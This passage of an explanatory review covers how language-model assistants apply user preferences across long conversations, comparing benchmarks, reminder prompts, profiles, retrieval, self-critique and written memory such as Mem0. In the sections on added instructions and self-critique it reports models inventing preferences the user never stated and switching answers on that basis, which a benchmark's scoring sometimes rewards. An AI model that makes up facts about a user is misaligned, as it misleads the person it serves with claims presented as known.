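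For 109 of the questions, a life event was the only evidence that the user's preference had changed. GPT-6 Astra got 20.2 per cent of these right and Gemini 4 Argon got 51.4 per cent. The annotators who checked the benchmark's answer key saw 36 questions of this kind, and the majority chose the intended preference on 83.3 per cent of them. They had an easier task, because they knew the old preference and which aspect of the user's tastes was in question, but their answers show that someone who knows what to look for can usually infer the new preference from the event.

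Difficulty inferring preferences from events can't explain all the errors, however. On the other 91 questions, the user had also expressed the new preference in a later conversation, and GPT-6 Astra still got only 35.2 per cent right. Even after the user stated the change outright, it got about half of the 200 questions wrong. The answer options may have caused some of these errors, since both models identified the intended preference in only about 82 per cent of options when they read them one at a time. But that is unlikely to explain so many errors, and the model seems to have often failed to apply a current preference that was in its context.

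Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *STALE* with a different benchmark, in which a later remark implicitly invalidates something the user said earlier. They find that keeping past evidence available for retrieval isn't enough, because a system also has to use the later evidence to update its account of the user's present situation.

### What newer models have improved

Zhao and colleagues found that models ignored almost all stated preferences, but this is no longer typical of the strongest models. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini used preferences without being prompted to in histories of 37,000 tokens, more than ten times the length at which most 2024 models' accuracy at following preferences had fallen below 10 per cent. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, was still much weaker at using preferences in free-form answers.

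Progress on changed preferences is also uneven. GPT-5 answered 12.2 per cent of HorizonBench's questions about them correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 38.4 per cent. The later models from the same companies, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent on the sample of 200. The samples differ, but gains of 16 and 25 points are probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions. GPT-6 Astra still scored far below the older Claude Opus 4.5, which got 51.3 per cent on the full set, so a newer and generally more capable model isn't necessarily better at this.

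There is less sign of progress on inferring preferences from passing remarks. On *PersonaMem-v2*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 43.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4 per cent, compared with 45.6 per cent for the older GPT-5-Chat. The two newer scores are each based on only 180 questions and have a standard error of nearly four points, so a small improvement between the OpenAI models is possible but a large one is unlikely.

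Real behaviour may be harder to interpret than these simulated conversations. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built user histories averaging 400,000 tokens from records of social media use. In almost 64 per cent of the recorded events, the person skipped a post, which might mean dislike, distraction or nothing at all. Current agents completed only a limited part of the benchmark. They had particular trouble reordering recommendations to suit the user and deciding when to act without being asked.

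## Prompts written by hand

The simplest remedy for a model that ignores a preference in its context is to add text to the prompt.

### Four kinds of added text

A reminder for the New Orleans question could read:

> What should I do in New Orleans? Take into account what I've told you I like and dislike.

This supplies proactiveness and leaves the other three abilities to the model.

A few-shot chain-of-thought prompt gives the model several worked examples, each with some reasoning before the answer:

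> A user who is afraid of heights asks what to see in Paris. A good answer would be "Since heights bother you, I'll skip the Eiffel Tower and suggest things at ground level, like the Musée d'Orsay or a walk along the canal." Now answer my question in the same way, using my preferences.

The examples supply proactiveness and also demonstrate preference following. They don't help the model find the remark about jazz.

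A profile states the preferences themselves:

> About the user: dislikes jazz, enjoys food markets, likes short answers.

Chat assistants usually have a settings field, called custom instructions in ChatGPT, where users can write a profile of their preferences. The application usually puts this profile in the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. The model then doesn't have to infer the preferences, because whoever wrote the profile has already done so, and it can retrieve them much more easily. It must still notice when a preference matters, such as a dislike of jazz on a trip to New Orleans, and act on it.

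Finally, a prompt can include samples of the user's own writing:

> Here are three emails I sent to friends about past trips. Write the New Orleans plan the way I would write it.

A model can use sample emails to infer a user's style, such as how long their sentences are and how much they joke. The emails show a preference like a dislike of jazz only if the user mentions it in one of them. Samples are therefore useful for ghostwriting but of little use for recommendations, which PrefEval and RealPref mostly test.

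### The reminder in 2024

Zhao and colleagues tested their reminder on three of the strongest models of 2024, using questions about where to eat while travelling.

| Model | 10 turns, unaided | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, unaided | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

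The scores are all multiples of 1/56, so there were probably 56 questions. Gemini's drop from 9 to 5 per cent at 300 turns would then be a difference of two answers.

At ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could evidently find and follow most of the preferences but needed a reminder to do so. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped it. Only o1-preview still improved, from 14 to 98 per cent, which means that it could find nearly every preference at that distance but rarely did so without the reminder. Its written reasoning may let it go back through the conversation when the prompt tells it to.

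Newer models didn't always benefit more. The older Claude 3 Sonnet got 96 per cent on the same topic at ten turns with the same reminder, about twice the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Reminder against worked examples

Zhao and colleagues also compared the reminder with a prompt containing five worked examples. These are the averages over all 20 topics, with explicit preferences and ten turns of unrelated conversation:

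| Model | Unaided | Reminder | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4% | 99.0% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8% | 91.7% | 77.1% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 15.2% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4% | 89.6% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% | 84.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5% | 45.7% | 49.2% |

The one-sentence reminder worked better than the examples for every model except Llama 3 70B, which did poorly with both. The gap for Claude 3 Sonnet was even wider at 300 turns, where it scored 55 per cent with the reminder and 26 per cent with the examples.

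The longer prompt led to worse answers even though it also tells the model to consider the user's preferences. One likely reason is that its examples bring other people's preferences into the context. They feature a vegan and someone with a phobia of insects, among others, and the prompt has to warn the model not to apply those preferences to the present user. In each example, the user also states the preference and asks the question together, so the examples don't demonstrate the harder task of recovering a preference from much earlier in a conversation.

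The order of the text may matter too. The examples come before the question, while the reminder comes after it, at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the reminder in both positions, so it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from its placement.

With the reminder in place, Claude 3 Sonnet followed a preference more often when the user had also stated preferences on other subjects. The researchers suggest that stating several preferences leads the model to treat them as a general constraint on its answers.

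### The same comparison on newer models

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the hardest preferences in RealPref, those that emerge from feedback scattered over several sessions. The history was 142,000 tokens long, and the last 105,000 were unrelated chat. Three worked examples, which had done harm in the earlier comparison, now helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini about as much as a reminder did.

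The examples don't seem to have helped much either. The few-shot prompt opens with the text of the reminder and closes with a version of it, so if the whole prompt performs about as well as the reminder alone, the examples in between added little. They could even inflate the awareness score, since the sample answer about a trip to Barcelona begins by naming the user's preference for boutique guesthouses, and the model can copy that opening.

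Both prompts fell behind retrieval at 247,000 tokens, and at 142,000 for two weaker models, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An instruction to consider the history therefore still helps only as far back as the model can reliably search, although that limit is now further back than Zhao and colleagues found in 2024.

### Invented preferences, contradictions and refusals

Added instructions also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. In PrefEval, models without added instructions typically erred by giving generic answers. A reminder or worked examples made these answers much rarer, but other errors replaced them.

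One error was inventing a preference. A reminder implies that the user has expressed a relevant preference, and a model that can't find it may make one up. Another error was contradiction, where the model states the right preference and then violates it. Unaided models rarely do this because they seldom state the right preference in the first place.

The third was refusal. Claude 3 Sonnet in particular often replied that it didn't have enough information about the user's preferences, even though they were in the conversation.

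These errors matter little in short conversations with a model that handles the reminder well. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, got 99 per cent right at ten turns. But invented preferences and unhelpful answers became more common as conversations grew longer, and the Claude models refused more often than the Mistral ones.

PrefEval's scoring rules penalize an answer more strictly for admitting that it can't follow the user's preference than for inventing a preference. The judge must mark an answer as unhelpful if it starts with such an admission, even when good suggestions follow. An invented preference counts as an error only if the answer also violates the real one. So "I can't tell what music you like, but the food markets are excellent" fails, while "since you love brass bands, try the food markets" passes if it doesn't violate the user's real preference. Many users would prefer the first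 answer because it tells them what to correct.

A more careful reminder might avoid some of this, for example: "If I've mentioned anything relevant, take it into account. If not, just answer the question." Zhao and colleagues' reminder has no such condition, but their retrieval prompt warns that the selected turns might all be unhelpful. Retrieval produced fewer invented preferences, perhaps partly because of this difference in wording.

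### What a reminder leaves to the model

A reminder to use the user's preferences can be enough when the user has stated them, as in "I don't like jazz". But if the model has to infer them from the user's choices, it can follow the reminder and still infer the wrong ones.

In one PrefEval dialogue, the assistant recommends four video games, and the user picks *Horizon Zero Dawn* over *Undertale*, *Stardew Valley* and *Celeste*, saying only that the others don't quite appeal. The benchmark records this as a dislike of pixel art. But the three rejected games are also small independent productions, while the chosen one is a big-budget adventure. A model that concludes that the user dislikes independent games has followed the instruction to consider the user's preferences but may still recommend the wrong thing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice among options doesn't always establish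 the preference behind it, so some of these errors are due to the benchmark.

The gap in scores between stated and implied preferences depends on the subject. With the reminder and ten turns of unrelated conversation, the six models averaged 65 per cent on dietary questions when the user had stated the preference outright, and 36 per cent when the user had only chosen among options. For hotels, the averages were 83 and 79 per cent. The prompt and the number of turns were the same for both subjects, so the reminder can't explain the difference. A choice of lunch may be open to more interpretations than a choice of hotel, since someone who picks the salad bar could be avoiding gluten, avoiding meat or saving money.

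The researchers also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it writes, in Mistral 7B. They saw no obvious difference between explicit and implicit preferences. This fits the idea that the model finds the right passage and then misreads it, but they compared only four pairs of examples, and did so by eye.

Stating a user's preference directly in the context, so the model doesn't have to infer it, can help. It helped GPT-6 Astra when Li and colleagues had the user announce that a preference had changed. A profile does something similar, since it replaces the evidence for a preference with the preference itself.

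### Do models follow a profile?

In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested one-sentence descriptions of users, such as "The user is direct and to-the-point". They gave Llama 3.1 8B five worked examples and a new question, with or without such descriptions. On a set of advice questions, a model judge rated the answers with descriptions as better personalised in 62.5 per cent of comparisons and worse in 20.2 per cent. On requests to a general assistant, they were rated better in 47.5 per cent and worse in 31.6 per cent.

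The judge matched two of the authors on only 62 per cent of its three-way verdicts, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the researchers took each description from a similar question and it was usually relevant. A profile in a settings page accompanies every question, including the many it has nothing to do with.

A model may not follow a description of the user even when it is relevant. In one example, a user asked how to liven up a party, and the prompt added that the user was sober and wanted no suggestions involving drink or drugs. A version of the model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, still suggested hiring a bartender to make cocktails. Another user wanted a short list and got ten ideas.

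Models trained this way sometimes adapted when a user described common needs, but rarely when the needs were uncommon. This is a serious weakness, because a user with common tastes gains little from writing a profile. But these models were small, and the experiments don't show how well current assistants follow custom instructions.

Models could also overlook a profile because of its position. Balepur and colleagues put the description next to the question, but in a chat assistant the profile normally comes before the whole conversation. PrefEval puts its preferences in roughly the same place, and the 2024 models often overlooked them there. The problem is probably smaller for a profile than for a passing remark, because developers train models to give special weight to the system prompt, but a long conversation still separates the profile from the question.

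Users who write their own profiles have to know what they prefer, guess which preferences will matter and remember to edit the text when they change their minds. They may also leave out a preference, such as a liking for jazz, because they don't think of it while filling in a settings page.

### Instructions learned from choices

A model can instead write the profile from the user's choices. Balepur and colleagues gave models a question and two answers, and asked for a short description of someone who would prefer a specified answer. To test the descriptions, they asked GPT-4o which answer the person described would choose. With descriptions by Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91 per cent of the time.

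The descriptions were nearly as accurate for the answers that most people had rejected. One question was whether brownies would be acceptable at a school cake drive. Most people preferred a plain yes, which suits someone who values simplicity. The rejected answer mentioned packaging, which a practical person might prefer. A plausible explanation of one choice may be wrong, so a reliable profile needs more evidence.

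Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, use 20 choices. Their method turns them into a system prompt in four steps:

1. A model reads the pairs of preferred and rejected answers and proposes rules that would explain the choices.
2. A program groups similar rules and removes duplicates.
3. The system tests the remaining rules on pairs it has set aside, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they predict the right choice.
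4. Another model combines the best rules into a prompt of 150 to 300 words.

For the jazz user, the result might include a rule to suggest food and daytime activities before live music. The user could read it and correct any mistakes, which isn't possible with a change in the weights.

The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 32B unmodified, with the learned prompt, and after DPO training on about 1,000 pairs. They used seven collections of preferences, covering subjects such as programming, mathematics and therapy. On average, a model judge chose the learned prompt over the unmodified model in 70 per cent of comparisons, and the DPO version over the unmodified model in 71 per cent. It chose the learned prompt over DPO in 75 per cent of direct comparisons.

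These three figures don't fit together well. Suppose each version had a single level of quality, and differences in quality determined how often it won, as in the reward model formula for ordinary preference training. The odds of the learned prompt beating DPO would then be

(0.70 / 0.30) / (0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.95

which corresponds to a win rate of about 49 per cent, far below 75. The judge was in fact often inconsistent. On 13 to 25 per cent of the questions in each collection, its three verdicts formed a circle, with each version beating one of the others and losing to the third. Random verdicts would do this 25 per cent of the time. The safer conclusion is that 20 choices turned into a prompt improved the model about as much as training on 50 times as many, which is still a striking result.

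Average results were about the same with 10 pairs as with 50, and pairs picked at random did better than pairs selected for quality. The form of the prompt seemed to matter more. With randomly chosen pairs, a connected paragraph beat DPO in 70 per cent of comparisons, while a numbered list of the same rules beat it in only 47 per cent. However, the judge in that test and the model that proposed the rules were both Gemma models.

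The method did worst on general requests to an assistant. The judge preferred responses produced with the learned prompt to those of the unmodified model only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for DPO. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the method works when a few rules can capture the preferences, and that general requests are too varied for this.

This matters for personalisation because the experiment learned one prompt for each collection, not one for each person. A person's taste in travel or prose style may well fit in a paragraph. But their choices across music, food, work emails and medical questions could be as mixed as the general requests, and 20 of those choices may include only one about jazz.

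## Workflows that retrieve past turns or check a draft

A reminder works only if the model can find the preference in the history by itself. A workflow can instead retrieve a few turns that look relevant and copy them into the prompt. It can also leave the search to the model and have it check a draft answer before the user sees it.

### Searching by shared words

A retrieval workflow first builds an index that lists which turns contain each word. A turn usually means the user's message together with the assistant's reply. The workflow drops very common words such as "what" and "in", and reduces related forms like "club" and "clubs" to a single stem. When the user asks a question, the workflow scores each turn on how well it matches the question and copies the top few, usually five or ten, into the prompt.

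BM25, a standard scoring formula, gives turn d a score for question q by adding up one term for each word w that they share:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / ( f + k₁(1 − b + b × length(d) / average length) )

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the turn. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repetition can add, and b, often 0.75, reduces the scores of long turns. IDF(w) gives rare words more weight. If n of the N turns contain the word, then

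IDF(w) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

Suppose the jazz user's history has 300 turns, of which 40 contain "new" and none contains "Orleans". Removing common words reduces "What should I do in New Orleans?" to "new" and "orleans". "I don't like jazz" contains neither word, so it scores 0. A turn of average length about connecting a new printer to a new router contains "new" twice and scores about 2.01 × 1.375 ≈ 2.8. The search therefore ranks the printer turn above the jazz turn, whatever the values of k₁ and b.

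### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions, so a program can compare a question a with a past turn d by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (a · d) / (|a| |d|)

Embeddings can connect New Orleans with jazz without any shared words, because the two often appear together in the embedding model's training text. But a workflow that retrieves only five past turns could still miss the remark about jazz. If the user once asked what to do in Chicago, Lisbon and three other cities, those five questions probably resemble the new one more closely. The workflow could retrieve all five and learn nothing about the user's taste in music.

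### Draft, critique, revise

Zhao and colleagues tested a self-critic workflow. The model first answers unaided, then writes a two-sentence critique of how well its answer follows the preferences the user stated earlier, and finally rewrites the answer.

Like a reminder, the critique prompts the model to consider the user's preferences, but it can't correct the draft unless the model finds the remark about jazz in the history.

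### Results on PrefEval

The PrefEval retrieval prompt contains the five turns most similar to the question and tells the model to follow any relevant preferences in them. It therefore includes a reminder of its own, and the best way to judge what the search adds is to compare it with the reminder alone. These are the average scores for explicit preferences across all 20 topics:

| Turns in between | Model | Reminder | Retrieval | Self-critique |
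|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.0% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | Claude 3 Haiku | 91.7% | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| 10 | Mistral 8x7B | 93.4% | 90.6% | 80.8% |
| 10 | Mistral 7B | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| 10 | Llama 3 8B | 84.5% | 88.1% | 74.0% |
| 10 | Llama 3 70B | 45.7% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| 70 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 86.8% | 77.7% | 63.1% |
| 70 | Claude 3 Haiku | 48.3% | 63.0% | 40.5% |
| 70 | Mistral 8x7B | 80.0% | 70.5% | 41.1% |
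| 70 | Mistral 7B | 46.2% | 73.0% | 21.1% |
| 300 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.9% | 69.8% | 21.6% |
| 300 | Claude 3 Haiku | 31.8% | 51.4% | 18.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval was best for most models, but this depends on the length of the conversation. Retrieval came first for only two of the six models at ten turns, but was clearly best for both models tested at 300 turns. It helped most when a model could no longer find the preference by itself.

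Self-critique did nearly as well as the other methods in short conversations, but its scores fell much faster as conversations grew longer. Llama 3 70B was an exception at ten turns, where self-critique scored 41 points higher than the reminder. Both methods gave the model the same history, so the model could evidently find most of the preferences, and the reminder must have failed for some other reason.

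The gap between retrieval and self-critique widened when preferences were implicit, revealed only by the user's choices among options. At ten turns, the six-model average for retrieval fell from 88.5 per cent with explicit preferences to 80.3 per cent with implicit ones, while the average for self-critique fell from 86.1 to 44.1 per cent. One possible reason is that the critique prompt refers to preferences the user "stated", and a user who picks the food market over the jazz club has only implied one.

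Retrieval may also have an advantage when the user reveals a preference through a choice, because the choice comes up in a conversation about a similar question. "What should I do with a free evening?" resembles "What should I do in New Orleans?" much more than "I don't like jazz" does. With retrieval at 70 turns, both Claude models did slightly better when the user revealed the preference through a choice than when the user stated it explicitly, but both Mistral models did worse.

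Results also varied widely by subject. With 300 turns in between, retrieval raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score on hotel questions from 43 per cent with the reminder to 88 per cent. On dietary questions, it lowered the score from 46 to 26 per cent.

When the search retrieved ten turns instead of five, it found the user's preference more often, but the model's answers didn't follow the preference any more often. The researchers suggest that the additional turns distracted the model.

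### When checking makes an answer worse

When models answered freely, self-critique beat the unaided model on average at every length in the table. On multiple-choice questions, it often did worse than the unaided model. At 84,000 tokens, the two Claude models got 53 and 46 per cent right unaided, and 37 and 28 per cent after revision. Zhao and colleagues read the revisions and found that when a model couldn't retrieve the preference, it tended to invent one and switch to another option at random.

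A simple calculation shows how costly this is. Suppose a model gets a share p of the questions right and then switches to one of the other three options at random on a share s of them. Its new score is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s / 3

If the model switched answers at random, a fall from 53 to 37 per cent would correspond to switching on about 43 per cent of the questions. Random switching lowers any score above 25 per cent, because the model switches away from right answers more often than to them.

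Checking a draft is less risky for free-form answers. The first draft almost always violates the preference, so an invented preference rarely spoils a good answer. The check also improves the draft more, because the New Orleans question doesn't mention preferences, whereas the multiple-choice question already includes an instruction to pick the option that fits them.

### Adding turns or replacing the history

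Retrieval can add the selected turns to the full history or use them in its place.

In RealPref, Guo and colleagues put the five retrieved turns after the history, which lengthened the average prompt by less than 1 per cent, from 146,927 tokens to 148,159. As in PrefEval, retrieval helped at lengths the model handled poorly. At 142,000 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could still search the history by themselves, and a plain reminder helped them about as much as retrieval did.

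Retrieval worked less well when users revealed their preferences through feedback spread over several sessions. Qwen3-235B with retrieval had an awareness score of 3.70 out of 5 in these cases, compared with 4.45 when users stated their preferences directly.

Zhao and colleagues don't say whether PrefEval's retrieved turns replaced the conversation history or were added to it, but their results suggest they were added. They report no retrieval scores for the Llama models at 70 turns or the Mistral models at 300, where the full history would have exceeded the models' context windows. Five retrieved turns alone would have fitted easily. However, they may have just tested the same models with every method.

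In their HorizonBench test, Li and colleagues replaced the history with only ten past turns for the 2,484 questions about changed preferences. They selected the turns with BM25 or one of two embedding models, or took the ten most recent.

| Model | Full history | BM25 | Smaller embedding | Larger embedding | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 42.8% |
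| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 17.8% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 17.5% | 14.1% |

Every method lowered every model's score. Claude Opus 4.5, which made the best use of the full history, lost about ten points with BM25, while GPT-4.1, which was already close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, lost 1.3 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, giving it the last ten turns without search worked as well as BM25.

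Whether replacement pays depends on how often the search succeeds. Let u be the model's accuracy with the full history, v its accuracy with only the relevant turn, and c its accuracy without either. If the search finds the relevant turn on a share r of questions, replacement gives rv + (1 − r)c. This beats the full history only when

r > (u − c) / (v − c)

Hayashi and Shin's snippet experiment gives all three numbers for *PersonaMem-v2*. Based on these numbers, a search would have to find the revealing snippet on about 68 per cent of questions for Claude Opus 5.5 and 60 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra for replacement to be worthwhile. This assumes that the other retrieved turns neither help nor distract the model.

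Adding retrieved turns to the full history is safer than replacing the history with them, because the model can still use the full history when the search fails. As models get better at using long histories, u increases, which raises the threshold for replacement.

### Why the search misses a change

HorizonBench is particularly hard for retrieval. BM25 found the conversation with the life event for only 18.5 per cent of questions, while a random draw of the same size found it for 22.1 per cent. BM25 found a statement of the current preference for 35.9 per cent of questions, compared with 31.4 per cent for the random draw.

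Resemblance to the question is a poor guide to which past turns matter here, because a user who talks about a fire or an award doesn't say how they now like to be encouraged. Suppose the jazz user's daughter takes up the trumpet, and the user starts looking forward to her band's concerts. The conversation about her first rehearsal may have little in common with a question about New Orleans. Even a search that connects the city with jazz may return the old "I don't like jazz" and miss the rehearsal.

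The errors fit this explanation. With retrieval, 37 to 47 per cent of wrong answers matched the user's old preference, compared with about 30 per cent when the same models had the full history.

A different embedding model is unlikely to solve this. The two that Li and colleagues tested shared an average of three or four turns out of ten (21 per cent of all the turns that either one selected), yet their accuracy never differed by more than 0.8 points.

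GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did no better when given exactly the relevant conversations, so even a perfect search would not fix the belief-update failure. Mem0, which writes memories before it receives the question, gave results only as good as those from the full history.

### Searching more than once

A single search uses the question's own words, but a model can also choose new search terms after seeing the results. For a question about New Orleans, it might search for the city's name, find nothing useful, and then try "music" and "nightlife". This is closer to what Anthropic calls an agent than to a workflow, because the model directs the search.

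Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, built a system of this kind called REFIND. In each of up to four rounds, the model chooses keywords and, optionally, a date range. BM25 scores the turns, and a second ranking favours sessions in which several turns match. The program returns five turns, each with up to two neighbours on either side, and skips sessions already shown. The model saves useful passages, and a separate call answers using only those passages.

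The researchers compared REFIND with other systems on about 2,800 questions in six sets, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. Average accuracy was 41.1 per cent with the full history, 48.8 per cent with one BM25 search and 58.2 per cent with REFIND. Four embedding models, which match meanings, scored between 26.8 and 41.8 per cent, all lower than BM25, which matches words.

However, these questions are about facts, and such questions usually mention what to look for. The New Orleans question doesn't, so the model would first have to infer that the user's taste in music matters. REFIND also did poorly when a question required combining several facts, some of which had changed. It got 8.8 per cent of these right, only slightly more than the 5 per cent with the full history.

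### Training the search on the final answer

Since similar texts aren't always useful, a developer can train the search to select whatever improves the answer. Nobody has labelled which past texts are useful, so Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, score the language model's output instead. They train the search, starting from an embedding model called Contriever, and leave the language model unchanged.

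Their first method is reinforcement learning. The search component turns its scores for a user's past texts into probabilities and draws one text, d. The language model then answers with d in its prompt, and the reward is

reward(d) = quality of the answer with d − quality of the answer with d₀

where d₀ is the text that the untrained search would have picked. Training makes texts with positive rewards more likely to come up again. If "I don't like jazz" leads to a better New Orleans plan than the question about Chicago does, the search can learn to prefer it even though the wording is less similar.

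The other method, distillation, tries each of the 16 texts that the untrained search ranks highest. It gives each text a target probability proportional to e raised to the quality of its answer, and trains the search to match those probabilities. These targets favour useful texts only slightly. If one text produces a right answer (worth 1) and the other 15 produce wrong ones (worth 0), the target is 15 per cent for the useful text and about 6 per cent for each of the others.

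The researchers tested both methods on LaMP using Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, with four retrieved texts in each prompt. The table below shows results for four of the seven tasks. The first two rows show accuracy, and the others show word overlap (ROUGE-1) from 0 to 100.

| Task | No retrieval | BM25 | Untrained Contriever | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Chosen per question |
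|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying citations | 50.2 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Tagging films | 35.9 | 38.7 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 43.0 |
| Writing email subject lines | 33.5 | 41.2 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| Paraphrasing tweets | 44.9 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Adding retrieval helped more than training the retriever. On the citation task, untrained Contriever scored 13.4 points higher than no retrieval, and training it by distillation added another 3.2. On the film task, neither kind of training improved on the untrained version, and on the tweet task, no single search method beat omitting the user's past texts.

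The method in the last column was more successful. The language model answers each question six times, once without retrieval and once with each of five search methods, and a separate trained model picks the answer to keep. This gave the best result on six of the seven tasks. Answers written without retrieval accounted for 8.5 to 18.4 per cent of the wins, depending on the task, so part of the benefit probably comes from recognising when the user's past texts don't help.

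Applying this training to an assistant would require a different measure of quality. LaMP provides a known answer to compare each output with, such as the subject line the user wrote. A New Orleans plan has no such answer, so a model judge or the user would have to score the outputs. Distillation would need up to 16 scores for every training question.

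## Workflows that keep written notes on the user

Retrieval searches the unedited history when the user asks a question. With written memory, most of the processing happens earlier, when a model has to decide what to note about the user without knowing which details will matter.

### How Mem0 turns a remark into a note

Mem0 is a memory system that developers can add to a chat assistant. In its original design, GPT-4o-mini made all the decisions about the notes (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025, *Mem0*).

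Suppose the user writes, "We left my cousin's wedding early because the band only played jazz, and I don't like jazz. Can you help me write a thank-you card?" The extraction prompt contains this message and the assistant's reply, the ten messages before them, and a summary of the whole conversation that a separate process updates periodically. The model extracts a list of facts from the new exchange, such as "dislikes jazz" and "left cousin's wedding early".

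An embedding search then finds the ten stored notes most similar to each fact, and the model chooses one of four operations:

- **Add** the fact if no stored note has the same meaning.
- **Update** a note if the fact adds detail to it, so that "dislikes jazz" becomes "dislikes jazz, especially long saxophone solos".
- **Delete** a note that the fact contradicts.
- **Do nothing** if the fact is already in the notes or is irrelevant.

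Losing information during extraction does the most damage because no later step can recover it. If the model treats the message as a request for a card and records only the wedding, the mention of jazz is lost. Errors can also occur when the system compares new notes with old ones. If the search misses an old note, the system may add a new one that contradicts it. If the model merges two notes too readily, a user who dislikes noisy jazz clubs can end up with a note saying that they dislike jazz.

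### When the user changes their mind

Suppose the user later says, "I've come round to jazz." The new fact contradicts the stored note, so the model selects the delete operation. In Chhikara and colleagues' published algorithm, this operation removes the old note but doesn't store the new fact. The assistant would no longer avoid jazz, but it would have no record that the user now enjoys it. A second fact from the same message, such as "went to a jazz concert in May", could indicate this if the model extracts one.

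A variant of Mem0 stores its notes as a graph of people and things joined by labelled relations such as "dislikes". It marks outdated relations as invalid but keeps them as a record of what the user used to think.

In April 2026, Mem0 replaced the four operations with one, adding. According to Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm*, updates had sometimes erased key details from the original note, and deletions had sometimes removed information that would have mattered later. Under the new design, "dislikes jazz" and "has come round to jazz" both stay in the store, and the answering model has to decide which is current. The 2025 answering prompt already included dates and an instruction to prefer the most recent of any contradictory notes, but this works only if the search returns the newer note.

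None of these designs helps much when the user only implies that a preference has changed. If the user's daughter joins a jazz band, the model may record "daughter plays the trumpet", which doesn't contradict "dislikes jazz", so the old note stays.

Li and colleagues tested written memory on changes of this kind in HorizonBench. GPT-4.1 answered 19.9 per cent of 1,492 questions correctly with Mem0's notes and 19.3 per cent with the full history. Random guessing would give 20 per cent, so the model made no measurable use of either source. We therefore can't tell from this test whether the notes kept what mattered.

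The second test, which uses matched evidence, is more informative. On its 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations and wrote notes of up to 400 words. The models were told to record any preference that had changed and why. They then answered using the notes and the final conversation.

| What the model answered from | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
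| The relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Its own notes on them | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Both models did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, although the loss for GPT-6 Astra could be as small as half a point. Gemini 4 Argon also chose the superseded preference more often with its notes, on 31.5 per cent of the questions compared with 23.5 per cent with the conversations. GPT-6 Astra chose it slightly less often with its notes, on 35.0 per cent compared with 38.0 per cent.

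The conversations had a median length of about 4,000 words, so the notes typically kept a tenth of the text or less. A fire at a restaurant could change many of the owner's preferences, and the note-writer had to choose what to record before it was given the question, which was about encouragement. Longer notes might lose less. However, the researchers had already removed the irrelevant conversations, which a real note-writer would have to sort through.

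### Selecting notes for a question

When the user asks a question, Mem0 searches the notes by similarity of meaning and puts the closest matches in the prompt. This search can miss the note about jazz for the same reason retrieval can miss the original remark. But notes are short, so many more of them fit in the prompt.

Chhikara and colleagues tested their system on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people, with about 200 questions on each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and a language model graded them against the correct ones.

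| What the model answered from | Tokens of context | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 3,616 | 68.4% |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% |
| Two retrieved passages (best setting) | about 512 | 61.0% |

Mem0's notes were more useful than retrieved passages but less useful than the whole conversation. The test questions suit search because they usually mention what to look for. An example in the judge's instructions is a question about what someone bought on their last trip to Hawaii.

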